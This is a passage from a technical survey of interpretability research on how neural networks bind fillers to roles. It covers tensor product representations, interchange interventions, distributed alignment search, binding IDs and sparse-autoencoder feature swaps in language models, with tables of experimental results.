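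Edits to the same kind of expression nevertheless succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. This is possible because those edits used pairs included in the fit. High intervention accuracy therefore doesn't require a general rule for combining numbers with positions, and there is no good evidence of such a rule for arithmetic. The tests with withheld pairs replaced whole representations rather than single parts. The algebra suggests that an edit with a calculated pair should work about as well, provided that whatever the fit misses is harmless.

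### Compositional vectors and poor generalisation

Researchers have long doubted that neural networks can easily handle new combinations of words and roles, which they might be expected to do if they combined the two by a general rule. As *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) recounts, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks structurally cannot compose their representations, and later researchers built benchmarks that train a network on some combinations and test it on others. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 benchmark by Kim and Linzen, in which networks translated English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Pretrained language models such as T5, from 2019, did substantially better on such benchmarks but still not perfectly. Much of this evidence comes from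 networks that are small or old by present standards, though McCoy and colleagues also cite weaknesses reported in 2024 and 2025.

These failures are consistent with the experiments on withheld pairs, because the target models had trained on every pair that the researchers withheld from the fits. But they are puzzling, because in a TPR the vectors for "hedgehog" and for "object" already determine the vector for "hedgehog as object".

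McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appear in their training data. Their example is word2vec, an early model known for the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Word2vec is a lookup table with one vector per word. Nothing in its design forces related words to have related vectors, so that regularity comes from training on text. If the text had never contained "queen", the vector for that word would have stayed arbitrary and the analogy would have failed, even with the vectors for all the other words just as orderly.

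The example shows that orderly vectors and poor generalisation can coexist, and McCoy and colleagues claim no more than that for it. It matches the hedgehog case only loosely, because "queen" would be a word absent from the training data, while "hedgehog" is a known word in a new role. A closer parallel would be a table with one trainable vector for each pair of word and role. Training could make the entries systematic wherever there was data, but the entry for "hedgehog as object" would keep its random starting value. Recurrent networks and transformers, by contrast, start from the same vector for "hedgehog" wherever it occurs and process it with the same learned parameters, so some of what they learn about subjects should carry over to objects. McCoy and colleagues leave the question of whether their explanation holds for these networks to future work.

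Research on image models offers a more optimistic result, but for an easier problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if a model's representations are exact sums of one vector per property, such as colour and shape, then two combinations for each value of a property are enough to work out all the others. For instance, the vector for a blue cube equals the vector for a blue ball, minus that for a red ball, plus that for a red cube. A classifier can read each property correctly even when the representations don't have this form. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that one can usually shift each representation slightly without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries, which destroys the exact sums but leaves every classification correct.

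However, blue is always a colour, so a blue cube is a new combination of two familiar filler-role pairs, but "hedgehog as object" is a new pair, which a sum of separate vectors can't supply. The guarantee also assumes that the sums hold for unseen combinations, and McCoy and colleagues propose that they may not.

Constituent surgery could test that proposal on a network with a separate encoder and decoder. A researcher would train the network on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject, fit a TPR to its vectors, and calculate the vector for "hedgehog as object". The researcher would then take the network's vector for a sentence with a familiar object and replace that object with the hedgehog. If the decoder produced the right output from this edited vector but failed on the encoder's own vector for the new sentence, the fault would lie in how the encoder builds its representations. If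 the decoder failed on both, it might be unable to use the new combination even when given the vector that the general rule predicts.

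## Swapping variables and bindings located by other methods

Constituent surgery starts from a theory of the whole activation, with a vector for every filler and role and a rule for combining them. Researchers can also edit symbolic variables with less theory, by finding the part of an activation that contains a variable's value and replacing that value with the one from another input. These experiments are a useful check on role-filler binding because the search for variables doesn't assume it.

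### Comparing a network with a small program

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method. The researcher writes a small program that might explain the network's behaviour, matches each variable in the program to a place in the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect on the program as changing the corresponding activation has on the network. If the effects always agree, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that remains correct under interventions.

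Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One possible program computes S = x + y and then returns S + z, so the inputs 1, 2, 3 give 6. For the inputs 4, 5, 6, S is 9. Putting this 9 into the first run makes the program return 9 + 3 = 12. The matching edit to the network, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a precise prediction. The researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds S from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3. If the activation does hold S, the network should also output 12. If it held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the sum of all three numbers, the output would be 15, and if the network didn't use it at all, the output would still be 6.

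A real network's outputs rarely match a program's on every pair of inputs, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the two outputs match. In this approach, the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then searches the network for it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, an early pretrained transformer. As in one of the earlier tests on sentence encoders, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A program can do this by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. The symbol to swap was the relation between two matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences. After a swap,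 BERT should treat the objects as if they had the relation from the other example, with everything else unchanged.

The experiment tested all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples at each place in the network. For almost every phrase, BERT matched the program on a sizeable subset of the examples. A recurrent network that solved 46 per cent of the task, compared with BERT's 88 per cent, matched it on much smaller subsets. Probes detected the relation between the objects at almost every place tested, but swaps worked at only a few.

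### Training a rotation to make the swap work

In these experiments, each variable had to occupy its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* how this requirement can hide a variable. They built a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two rotated values and answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. The inputs "false, true" become (−0.34, 0.94), and "true, true" becomes (0.60, 1.28).

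Changing the first input of "false, true" to true should make the answer true. But copying the first number across gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the answer stays false. The swap works if the researcher rotates both pairs back by 20 degrees, copies the first number, and rotates the result forwards. This gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. If R is the rotation and P keeps only the rotated dimensions assigned to the variable, the edited activation is

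h′ = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

The source is the input that supplies the new value, and the base is the input whose run the researcher edits. Each training step performs a swap, compares the network's output with the output of the program after the same swap, and adjusts R, but not the network, to reduce the difference. The researcher must choose how many dimensions each variable gets, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

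Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that compared two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so A A B B and A B C D are true, while A B C C is false. The obvious program checks each pair for a match and compares the two results. In A B C C, changing the left result from "no match" to "match" should make the answer true. With the best trained rotation, every swap in the network's first layer had the predicted effect. Searching through groups of neurons reached 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50.

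They also trained a second rotation to find the identity of the first object within the dimensions for the left result. Its accuracy was no better than guessing, so these dimensions appear to encode whether the two objects match, not the objects themselves. A TPR with one term per object has no term for this information, because it depends on both objects. Describing this layer as a TPR would require using "match" and "no match" as fillers.

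A test on BERT had the opposite result. The model had to judge, for example, whether talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. A trained rotation located a variable for whether one word implies the other, again with 100 per cent accuracy. But a second rotation split this variable into two parts, one for each word, with up to 98 per cent accuracy, so the supposed symbol was really a pair of words. The swap alone couldn't reveal this, because copying both words also copies the relation between them.

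Distributed alignment search differs from DISCOVER mainly in its training objective. It trains the rotation to produce the desired effect, whereas DISCOVER fits vectors to a network's activations and is never trained on the effect of an edit. A successful edit with DISCOVER therefore confirms a prediction that could easily have failed, while the accuracies above for distributed alignment search come from the same data that trained the rotations. Geiger and colleagues also tried distributed alignment search on networks with random, untrained parameters. It found nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large enough network can therefore contain directions that make a swap work even though it has never learned the task.

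Distributed alignment search can ignore anything in an activation that doesn't affect the output, while DISCOVER has to account for the whole activation, including parts that the network may never use. The rotation found by distributed alignment search shows where a variable's value is, but the researcher still has to copy a new value from a run on another input. Unlike DISCOVER, it gives no rule for calculating the representation of "clever" as the object's adjective from the vectors for "clever" and for that position.

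### Labels that connect a person to a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked which city Bob lives in, a model should answer "Bangkok". It therefore has to represent which person belongs with which country. They proposed that the model attaches a label, or binding ID, to each name and each country, with the same label for those that belong together. In vector form,

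Alice's activation ≈ Alice + first person label

France's activation ≈ France + first country label

Bob and Thailand have the second labels. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt could not measure the labels directly, so they estimated the difference between them. They subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries varied across samples, so the average was mostly the difference between the labels. Adding it to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap the two labels but leave the countries unchanged. The model should then treat Alice as living in Bangkok and Bob as living in Paris. They did the same for the people's labels.

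The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still preferred the original, correct city. The score compares only the two cities that fit the context, so 0.00 means the model always preferred the other one.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
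| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the last row, two edits that each reverse the answers cancel out when combined, as they should if the model only checks whether labels match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The new bindings also worked in further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to use added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" to say which colour Elizabeth likes. Exchanging one set of labels reduced accuracy on the original answers from 73–79 per cent to 24–28 per cent, and exchanging both sets restored it to at least 71 per cent.

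The labels do not simply record where words appear in the text. In LLaMA models, attention handles each token's position separately from its activation, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two people, the answers hardly changed. Labels also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, the model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the label differences and put them back. It was right 87 per cent of the time with labels from sentences that listed all the people before all the countries, and 80 per cent with labels from sentences about favourite foods. With random vectors, it was right 31 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

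As in role-filler binding, the vector for "France" and the vector for its place in the structure can vary separately. However, the roles are unusual because "first pair" is an order label that a person and a country share, and it contains no information about living anywhere.

Adding a filler to a role is a special case of a TPR followed by W. If every filler vector f and every role vector r has an extra entry equal to 1, their outer product contains all the entries of both, so W can output f + r and ignore the rest. The sum is enough here because Alice and Bob have separate activations. In a single activation for the whole text, the sum would be Alice + Bob + first + second, which doesn't show who is first. Additive labels therefore could not explain how a full stop encodes the order of a sentence.

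Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave another model a list of answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and asked it to classify a film review by letter. Copying only the activations for the last part of the word "Negative" or "Positive" and the space after it exchanged the letters almost completely. Those tokens were the same in both prompts, so their activations must have contained the letter itself. McCoy and colleagues likewise needed several words per activation to describe gpt-oss-20b.

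### Finding an item by place, partner or pointer

Feng and Steinhardt's texts contained two or three pairs. In longer lists, order labels only partly explain how a model finds an item. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of 20 groups and designed swaps that could distinguish between three ways of finding an item.

In a shorter example, the original prompt says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original prompt. The activations for the original list stayed the same, so the model could use the copied information only to search that list.

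| What the copied activation specifies | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing used in the search | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found the same mixture in all of them. In Gemma-2-2b, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the other answers were items near the position that the copied activation specified, as if the model were using only an approximate position.

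This would make sense if neighbouring places in a long list had similar labels. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that a model can use new labels made by combining old ones, but mixes up labels that are too similar. Their nearly perfect swaps may therefore depend on having very few pairs to distinguish.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more exact, and which one matters depends on word order. After "Tim loves tea", a model can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for the activation that contains both "Tim" and "tea". It can't do the same for "Who loves tea?", because it computed the activation for "Tim" before it received "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the model must find a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to retrieve the name.

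The copied activation may instead have already contained the answer. To test this, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which did not appear in the original list. If the activation contained the answer, the model should have said "cod". It did not say "cod" when they copied the activation from the layer just before retrieval, but it did when they copied it from one layer later. At the earlier layer, the activation evidently contained a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original list.

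They then tried to predict the model's preferences after any such swap. For each item in the list, their formula adds three terms: a bell curve centred on the specified position, a bonus if the item is in the specified word's group, and a bonus if the pointer specifies that item. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored 0.95 on average. A formula with a single exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely.

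Role-filler binding can accommodate two of these mechanisms fairly easily. An order label is a role, and so is "the thing that Tim loves", although that role depends on another filler. The pointer is harder to fit because it identifies an item regardless of the item's role. But these swaps changed the activation used for the search, not the activations that hold the list, so the pointer could be a step in reading a role-filler structure, which would be compatible with a TPR. In practice, editing an item's order label may fail if the model finds the item through its partner.

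### Changing the function but keeping the programming language

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, applied a similar approach to programming. Their symbols were the function that a program computes, the language it is written in, and the strategy, which could be iteration (a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself). They proposed that the model's internal state after a programming request is approximately

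Z = Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

To edit it, the researchers first needed a place where the model kept all this information. They ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction and, once the model had processed the prompt, blocked its access to the task description. The strongest of 26 models could still write many of the programs, so the activations for the final instruction must have contained the task. For the main experiments, they chose two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, and added the recurrent network RWKV-7. In the transformers, they edited the final instruction's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use when they attend to it.

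Suppose the prompt asks for a Rust program that adds up the digits of a number, and the researchers want one that multiplies them. For each of the other programming languages, they subtract the state for "add up the digits" from the state for "multiply the digits". They then average these differences and add the result to the state for the Rust prompt. The model should now write a Rust program that multiplies digits, even though the edit was computed without any Rust programs. This relies on the same cancellation as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", but producing a working program is much harder than finding the nearest word.

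The researchers used four functions and nine languages, leaving out Python because models choose it by default. An edit counted as a success only if the program was in the right language and passed six tests. Edits estimated from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits estimated from the same language. Starting from a prompt that specified neither function nor language and adding vectors for both also worked well. Adding function, language and strategy together was much harder. The same edits had no comparable effect on Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code.

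These results support the idea that the contributions are separate and additive, as a TPR also predicts. But they don't test whether a filler keeps its identity across roles, because "Rust" can only be a language and "multiply the digits" can only be a function. An unrelated vector for each possible value would be enough to explain the results.

Another experiment came closer to combining symbols with one another. The researchers estimated vectors for modifications such as "square the result" or "double the result" and added them to functions that had not been used in the estimate. The prompts used for the estimate also differed from the test prompts in language and wording. The edits produced the correct modified function in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV-7, 88 for Qwen3.6-27B, and 71 and 48 for the two Gemma models. Random vectors and vectors for the wrong modification never produced it. The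 modification often appeared even in incorrect programs, including 48 of RWKV-7's 49, which contained it in some form.

The separation between the factors is imperfect. When Christensen and colleagues took the strategy vector from Haskell alone and used it to request iteration in Java, a Gemma model wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell, instead of the loop it wrote when asked in words. They suggest adding a correction that depends on strategy and language together, which a sum with one term per factor cannot express.

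Averaging over several languages suppresses such effects, but it can also remove part of the symbol. In another experiment, the researchers showed the models a program for an invented function called kanex, which adds 1 to each digit before summing. They then transferred the resulting state to a prompt that named a language but contained no program. With a state from a single language, one of the Gemma models wrote a correct program in 42 of 50 cases. With the average over languages, it left out the step of adding 1 and wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages.

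The edits were also less successful when the wording differed between the prompts that supplied the vectors and the prompt being edited. They mostly failed on Mistral-Small-3.2, which lost much of its programming ability when it could no longer attend to the task description. Christensen and colleagues point out that Mistral may represent the factors equally well elsewhere.

### The event in question and the answer attached to it

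In the programming experiments, the researchers wanted to change each factor without disturbing the others. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (Song, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied two factors that compete in speech models. These models receive several recordings and then answer a written question. In one example, an earlier recording says that Camille Russell's backpack is orange and a later one says that her suitcase is purple. When asked about the suitcase, MOSS-Audio chose "orange", although it answered correctly when given only the recording about the suitcase.

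The researchers distinguished between the role (which event the question asks about) and the value (the answer that the other recording supplies). To find the role, they changed the question but not the recordings and measured how the activations differed. To find the value, they kept the question and changed the colour, time, place or quantity in the irrelevant recording. They summarised the role differences in four dimensions, removed anything along those dimensions from the value differences, and summarised what remained in four dimensions too. Unlike distributed alignment search, this procedure doesn't train on the effect of a swap.

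A role edit should move the model towards the event in the other question without copying that question's answer. The researchers therefore took the role from an example with different answers and measured how much the gap between the scores for the later and earlier events changed. At layer 24, the gap moved in the intended direction by 0.99 in MOSS-Audio and 0.63 in a second model, MiMo-Audio. A change of 0.99 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7, so these edits shift the model's preference but may not change its final choice.

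Role edits had their largest effects at layers 22 and 23 of 36, where the gap moved by 1.15 in MiMo-Audio and 2.14 in MOSS-Audio. Value edits were already strong at layer 16. At that layer, adding a value edit to a role edit moved the gap by a further 0.95 in MiMo-Audio and 1.51 in MOSS-Audio. This added effect matters because the value from the wrong event should no longer affect a model that had fully selected the right one.

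Overlapping roles in a TPR could explain why the wrong colour still affects the answer, because unbinding the right event would also return part of the wrong colour's vector. But Song and colleagues also found that a wrong value can affect the answer by a route that bypasses selection. In multiple-choice questions, MOSS-Audio chose the value from the irrelevant recording in 175 of 2,048 cases. Blocking access to that recording in the second half of the network still left 124 of these errors. When the researchers then replaced the activations for the question and answer options with those from a run in which the question could not attend to the irrelevant recording in the first half either, only 6 errors remained. The wrong value had evidently reached those activations early on, where it could affect the answer even if the model later identified the right event. On errors that the models made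 without any intervention, strengthening the role and counteracting the wrong value each improved the answers, and doing both helped most.

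## Editing single directions and learned features

Researchers often edit language models using simpler units than filler-role pairs. The unit may be a single direction for a concept, as in steering, or one of thousands of directions that an algorithm has found in the activations. Such a unit might represent China or baseball, but it has no explicit position. The algorithm doesn't require a hypothesis about the task, which distributed alignment search needs to train its swaps.

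### Changing one learned feature

Researchers usually learn features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds the results to a fixed vector. Training reduces the squared distance between h and this reconstruction, Dec(z), and penalises the number of active features. Researchers don't choose the features beforehand, so they have to work out what each one stands for, often from the texts in which it is active.

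To make an edit, the researcher encodes the activation, changes one or more strengths to get z′, and adds the difference between the two reconstructions:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Suppose the activation h is (2.1, 3.9). The feature for "China" has the vector (1, 0) and strength 2, and the feature for "capital" has the vector (0, 1) and strength 4. With no fixed vector, the reconstruction is (2, 4), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, −0.1). An edit then sets the strength of "China" to 0 and the strength of "Nigeria", which has the vector (1, 1), to 2. The reconstruction becomes (2, 6), and adding the same remainder gives an edited activation of (2.1, 5.9).

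In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use an equivalent method, decoding the edited strengths and adding back the original reconstruction error. Constituent surgery has the same form, since it also exchanges fitted vectors and leaves the remainder unchanged. If only one feature changes, the edit adds a multiple of that feature's vector, so it is a form of steering whose strength depends on how active the feature already was.

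The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter even when it is tiny. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from written instructions and camera images. One of them, OpenVLA, succeeded in 68 per cent of simulated runs, but in none when the researchers replaced its layer 16 activations with their reconstructions, even though they changed no features and the reconstructions explained 99.9 per cent of the variance. OpenVLA expresses each action as seven tokens with 256 possible values each, so a small error can produce the wrong value, and these errors build up as the robot moves. A second model, π0.5, produces continuous actions and still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with reconstructed activations at every layer tested.

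### Exchanging China for Nigeria

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) swapped whole groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The features came from existing autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, they took the most active features in every layer and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations rose and fell together across the tokens. They then removed any feature active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, which left separate groups of linked features.

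Researchers inferred what a group represented by switching it off and seeing how the model's output changed. With one group off, the model's top answers to a question about China's capital were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so they took that group to represent China. With another off, the most likely continuations included "China" itself, so they took that group to represent the relation "capital of".

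To exchange one concept or relation for another, they set the features for the one in the prompt to zero and raised those for the other. When they replaced China's features with Nigeria's in a prompt about China's language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71 per cent. Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, which are also spoken in Nigeria, were among its next choices. When they exchanged both the country and the relation in a prompt about China's currency, the model gave 70 per cent to Abuja, Nigeria's capital.

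The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the answer that the exchange called for. The country questions covered the capital, currency and language of ten countries. The translation questions covered eleven English words and three languages, and the verb questions covered eight verbs and five changes, such as the past tense or a synonym. Without edits, the model answered every question correctly.

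| Exchanged | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96 | 75 | 48 |
| Relation | 93 | 98 | 23 |
| Both | 90 | 64 | 19 |

Editing whole groups of features worked better than editing single ones. Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation reduced success on the country questions to 83 per cent for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both.

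Some of the failures suggest that the labels were wrong. Edits that should have produced the past tense of "sink" produced "sought" and "slid", so the group for "sink" may stand for words that begin with s. The public descriptions of individual features helped little. For example, none of the descriptions in the groups from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues therefore chose the groups by hand, using different rules for different tasks.

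They measured side effects by switching groups off and asking questions that should not depend on them. Switching off country groups left accuracy at 100 per cent on other country questions and on verbs, but reduced it to 93 per cent on translation. Switching off translation groups reduced accuracy on other translations to 83 per cent. The verb groups were much less specific. With them off, the model correctly answered 73 per cent of country questions, 64 per cent of translations and 63 per cent of other verb questions. An exchange also involves raising the new features, which could cause separate damage that these figures don't cover.

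Deng and colleagues also replaced each activation with the edited reconstruction, discarding the part of the activation that the reconstruction didn't capture. This evidently did little harm here, since accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in several tests.

### Simpler ways to change an answer

In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for methods that make a model bring up a given topic, such as baseball, while it follows an unrelated instruction. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Prompting, which just asks the model to include the topic, did best by a wide margin, and sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple baselines.

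Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poorly chosen features caused much of this gap. They used Gemma 2 9B and posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. On several forums, features they selected this way scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices inside the model, though prompting still scored higher.

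The new comparison is somewhat more favorable to the features. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, and they tuned the strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the model handled these simpler topics better. A random sample of features with their public labels again did badly, which supports the view that selection matters. Jørgensen and Hansen consider feature steering a form of "controlled damage", more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

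Researchers can also change a model's answer without a dictionary. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use sentences such as "The key ... on the table" and calculate which change to the activation most raises the score of "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, the best direction is the model's output vector for "are" minus its output vector for "is". On two sets of grammatical tests, their method was more reliable than earlier ones at changing the intended property while leaving others alone.

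Such an edit requires no theory of what the activation contains, so a changed answer is weak evidence for any such theory. Khorasani and colleagues have to specify the new answer in advance, whereas Deng and colleagues specified only a country and a relation, and the model produced "Abuja". This result is better evidence that the groups stand for Nigeria and for capitals.

### One feature for each pair

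None of these exchanges required the model to track position. Each question by Deng and colleagues concerned one country, and a country and a relation could not switch positions.

Suppose the activation at the full stop of "the actor will see the chef" has one feature for "actor" and one for "chef". Swapping the two people in the sentence would leave these features unchanged, just as it would leave a plain sum of word vectors unchanged. A researcher could instead edit just the activation at the word "actor", where the position in the text identifies the person, but later activations contain information about both people.

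The dictionary can represent the difference if it has one feature for the actor as subject and another for the actor as object. The training penalty may even favour such features. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a tendency to learn one feature for "red triangle" rather than separate features for "red" and "triangle". The combined feature can reconstruct the activation equally well with one active feature instead of two.

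However, this amounts to a separate vector for every pair of word and role, and nothing in the dictionary links "the actor" as subject to "the actor" as object. Zhang and McCoy's sentences draw their subjects and objects from the same 77 nouns and use five verbs. A dictionary of pairs needs 159 features to represent them, while a TPR needs 82 word vectors and three role vectors.

Labelling features in advance doesn't remove this difficulty. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature in a GPT-2 autoencoder for each relation and trains it to be active when a question concerns that relation. At least 10,000 unlabelled features account for the rest of the activation. A feature for "born in" would indicate that a question is about someone's birthplace, but not who was born where.

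A model may represent positions even when linear directions fail to reveal them. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), studies in which models of images and text failed to tie attributes to the right objects relied mainly on linear probes, which may need exponentially many dimensions for this purpose. In one experiment by Zhang and McCoy, a recurrent network reversed every list of six numbers correctly, although a linear probe identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time. When they replaced the network's vectors with fitted TPRs, it still reversed 99.96 per cent of the lists.

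### Squares and colours in Othello

A set of separate directions may also have a common structure that nobody has looked for. Lee and colleagues tested this on the Othello network, which learned from move records alone and has activations of 512 numbers. Ordinary linear probes use 192 directions to read the board, one for each combination of a square and its contents. The TPR probe instead gives each square a vector r of 52 numbers and each of the three possible contents a vector f of two numbers. A learned map turns the activation into a binding matrix B with 52 rows and two columns, and the score for contents c on square s is

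score = r_sᵀ B f_c

Two numbers are enough to distinguish a square's three possible contents because only the differences between the scores matter. In the trained probe, one axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the player's own stones from the opponent's.

Both kinds of probe read the board with 99 per cent accuracy, but the TPR probe has 56,582 adjustable numbers and the linear probes have 98,304. To check whether any compression of the linear probes would do as well, Lee and colleagues approximated the probes' 192 directions using the best possible set of 80, which takes about as many numbers as the TPR probe. Accuracy fell to 85 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent took 120 directions and about 1.5 times as many numbers as the TPR probe.

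They also edited the model's representation of 1,000 positions. In each position, they chose an occupied square and either changed its stone to the other player's or removed it, making sure that the new board was possible and allowed different moves. The linear edit added the direction for the new contents. The TPR edit changed the binding matrix by r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ, and an approximate inverse of the learned map turned this change into a vector to add to the activation. They applied each edit at every layer and counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed.

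Both kinds of edit brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. The researchers tried ten strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5, for each position, which makes the test rather lenient. More importantly, the linear edits worked as well as the TPR edits, so we can't tell from these results which description is closer to what the network does.

The square vectors are more informative. Among the vectors Lee and colleagues found most similar to each square's own, about 60 per cent belonged to neighbouring squares on the board. The distances between rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variance in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24 per cent for their artificial activations, which were built from unrelated random vectors. The design of the probe and the statistics of real games therefore produce some, but not all, of this geometry by themselves.

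Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours. When the square vectors have 64 numbers, one for each square, their probe is the 192 linear directions written in another form. The squares have to share dimensions only in smaller versions of the probe.

### Probes and autoencoders calculated from a TPR

Zhang and McCoy started from a fitted tensor product representation and calculated what the linear probes and autoencoder features should be, without training either.

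To build a probe that identifies the subject, they approximately invert W to recover the TPR matrix, unbind the subject, and compare the result with every word vector. Each step is linear, so the steps combine into a single matrix. For an autoencoder feature such as "actor as subject", they compare the result only with the vector for "actor" and set negative values to zero. The feature for "actor as object" uses the same word vector with a different unbinding vector, so this construction shows how the two features are related, which an ordinary dictionary does not.

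The calculated probes were mostly about as accurate as the trained ones. On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the trained probe for the subject was right 99.83 per cent of the time and the calculated probe 100 per cent. The largest gap on sentences was for ModernBERT, where the trained probe scored 99.26 per cent and the calculated one 89.61. The two kinds of probe also tended to fail in the same places. For the recurrent network whose first number was hard to read, the trained probe scored 58.70 per cent and the calculated one 57.34.

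The table compares three versions of the autoencoder. The unsupervised version learned its own features, and the supervised version had 159 features with labels such as "actor as subject". The calculated version had one feature for each pair. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. Feature quality is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't, so 50 per cent is chance. All figures are percentages.

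| Model | Variance: unsupervised | Variance: supervised | Variance: calculated | Quality: unsupervised | Quality: supervised | Quality: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.03 | 96.76 | 92.89 | 72.52 | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 98.89 | 98.66 | 96.79 | 92.63 | 97.26 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.85 | 96.48 | 91.63 | 80.84 | 99.40 | 99.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.10 | 99.79 | 99.32 | 94.11 | 99.78 | 94.92 |
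| OLMo-2-13B | 98.43 | 98.94 | 98.22 | 93.97 | 99.85 | 99.32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.97 | 99.09 | 98.46 | 97.94 | 99.45 | 99.92 |

For the last three models, the calculated autoencoders explain 98 or 99 per cent of the variance, but the TPRs they are based on explain only 64 to 74 per cent. This is probably because a TPR treats each pair as either present or absent, whereas an autoencoder calculates a strength for each pair from the same activation that it then has to reconstruct. Feature quality is better evidence than these reconstruction figures that the calculated directions pick out the right words in the right roles.

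Even perfect quality would not show that the features share word vectors, because these fits had enough dimensions to treat every pair as a unit. Zhang and McCoy's fits with pairs withheld test sharing better. Zhang and McCoy used the calculated autoencoders only to read and reconstruct activations. They tested the TPR's effect on behaviour separately, by constructing patches.

### Reading bindings through random codes

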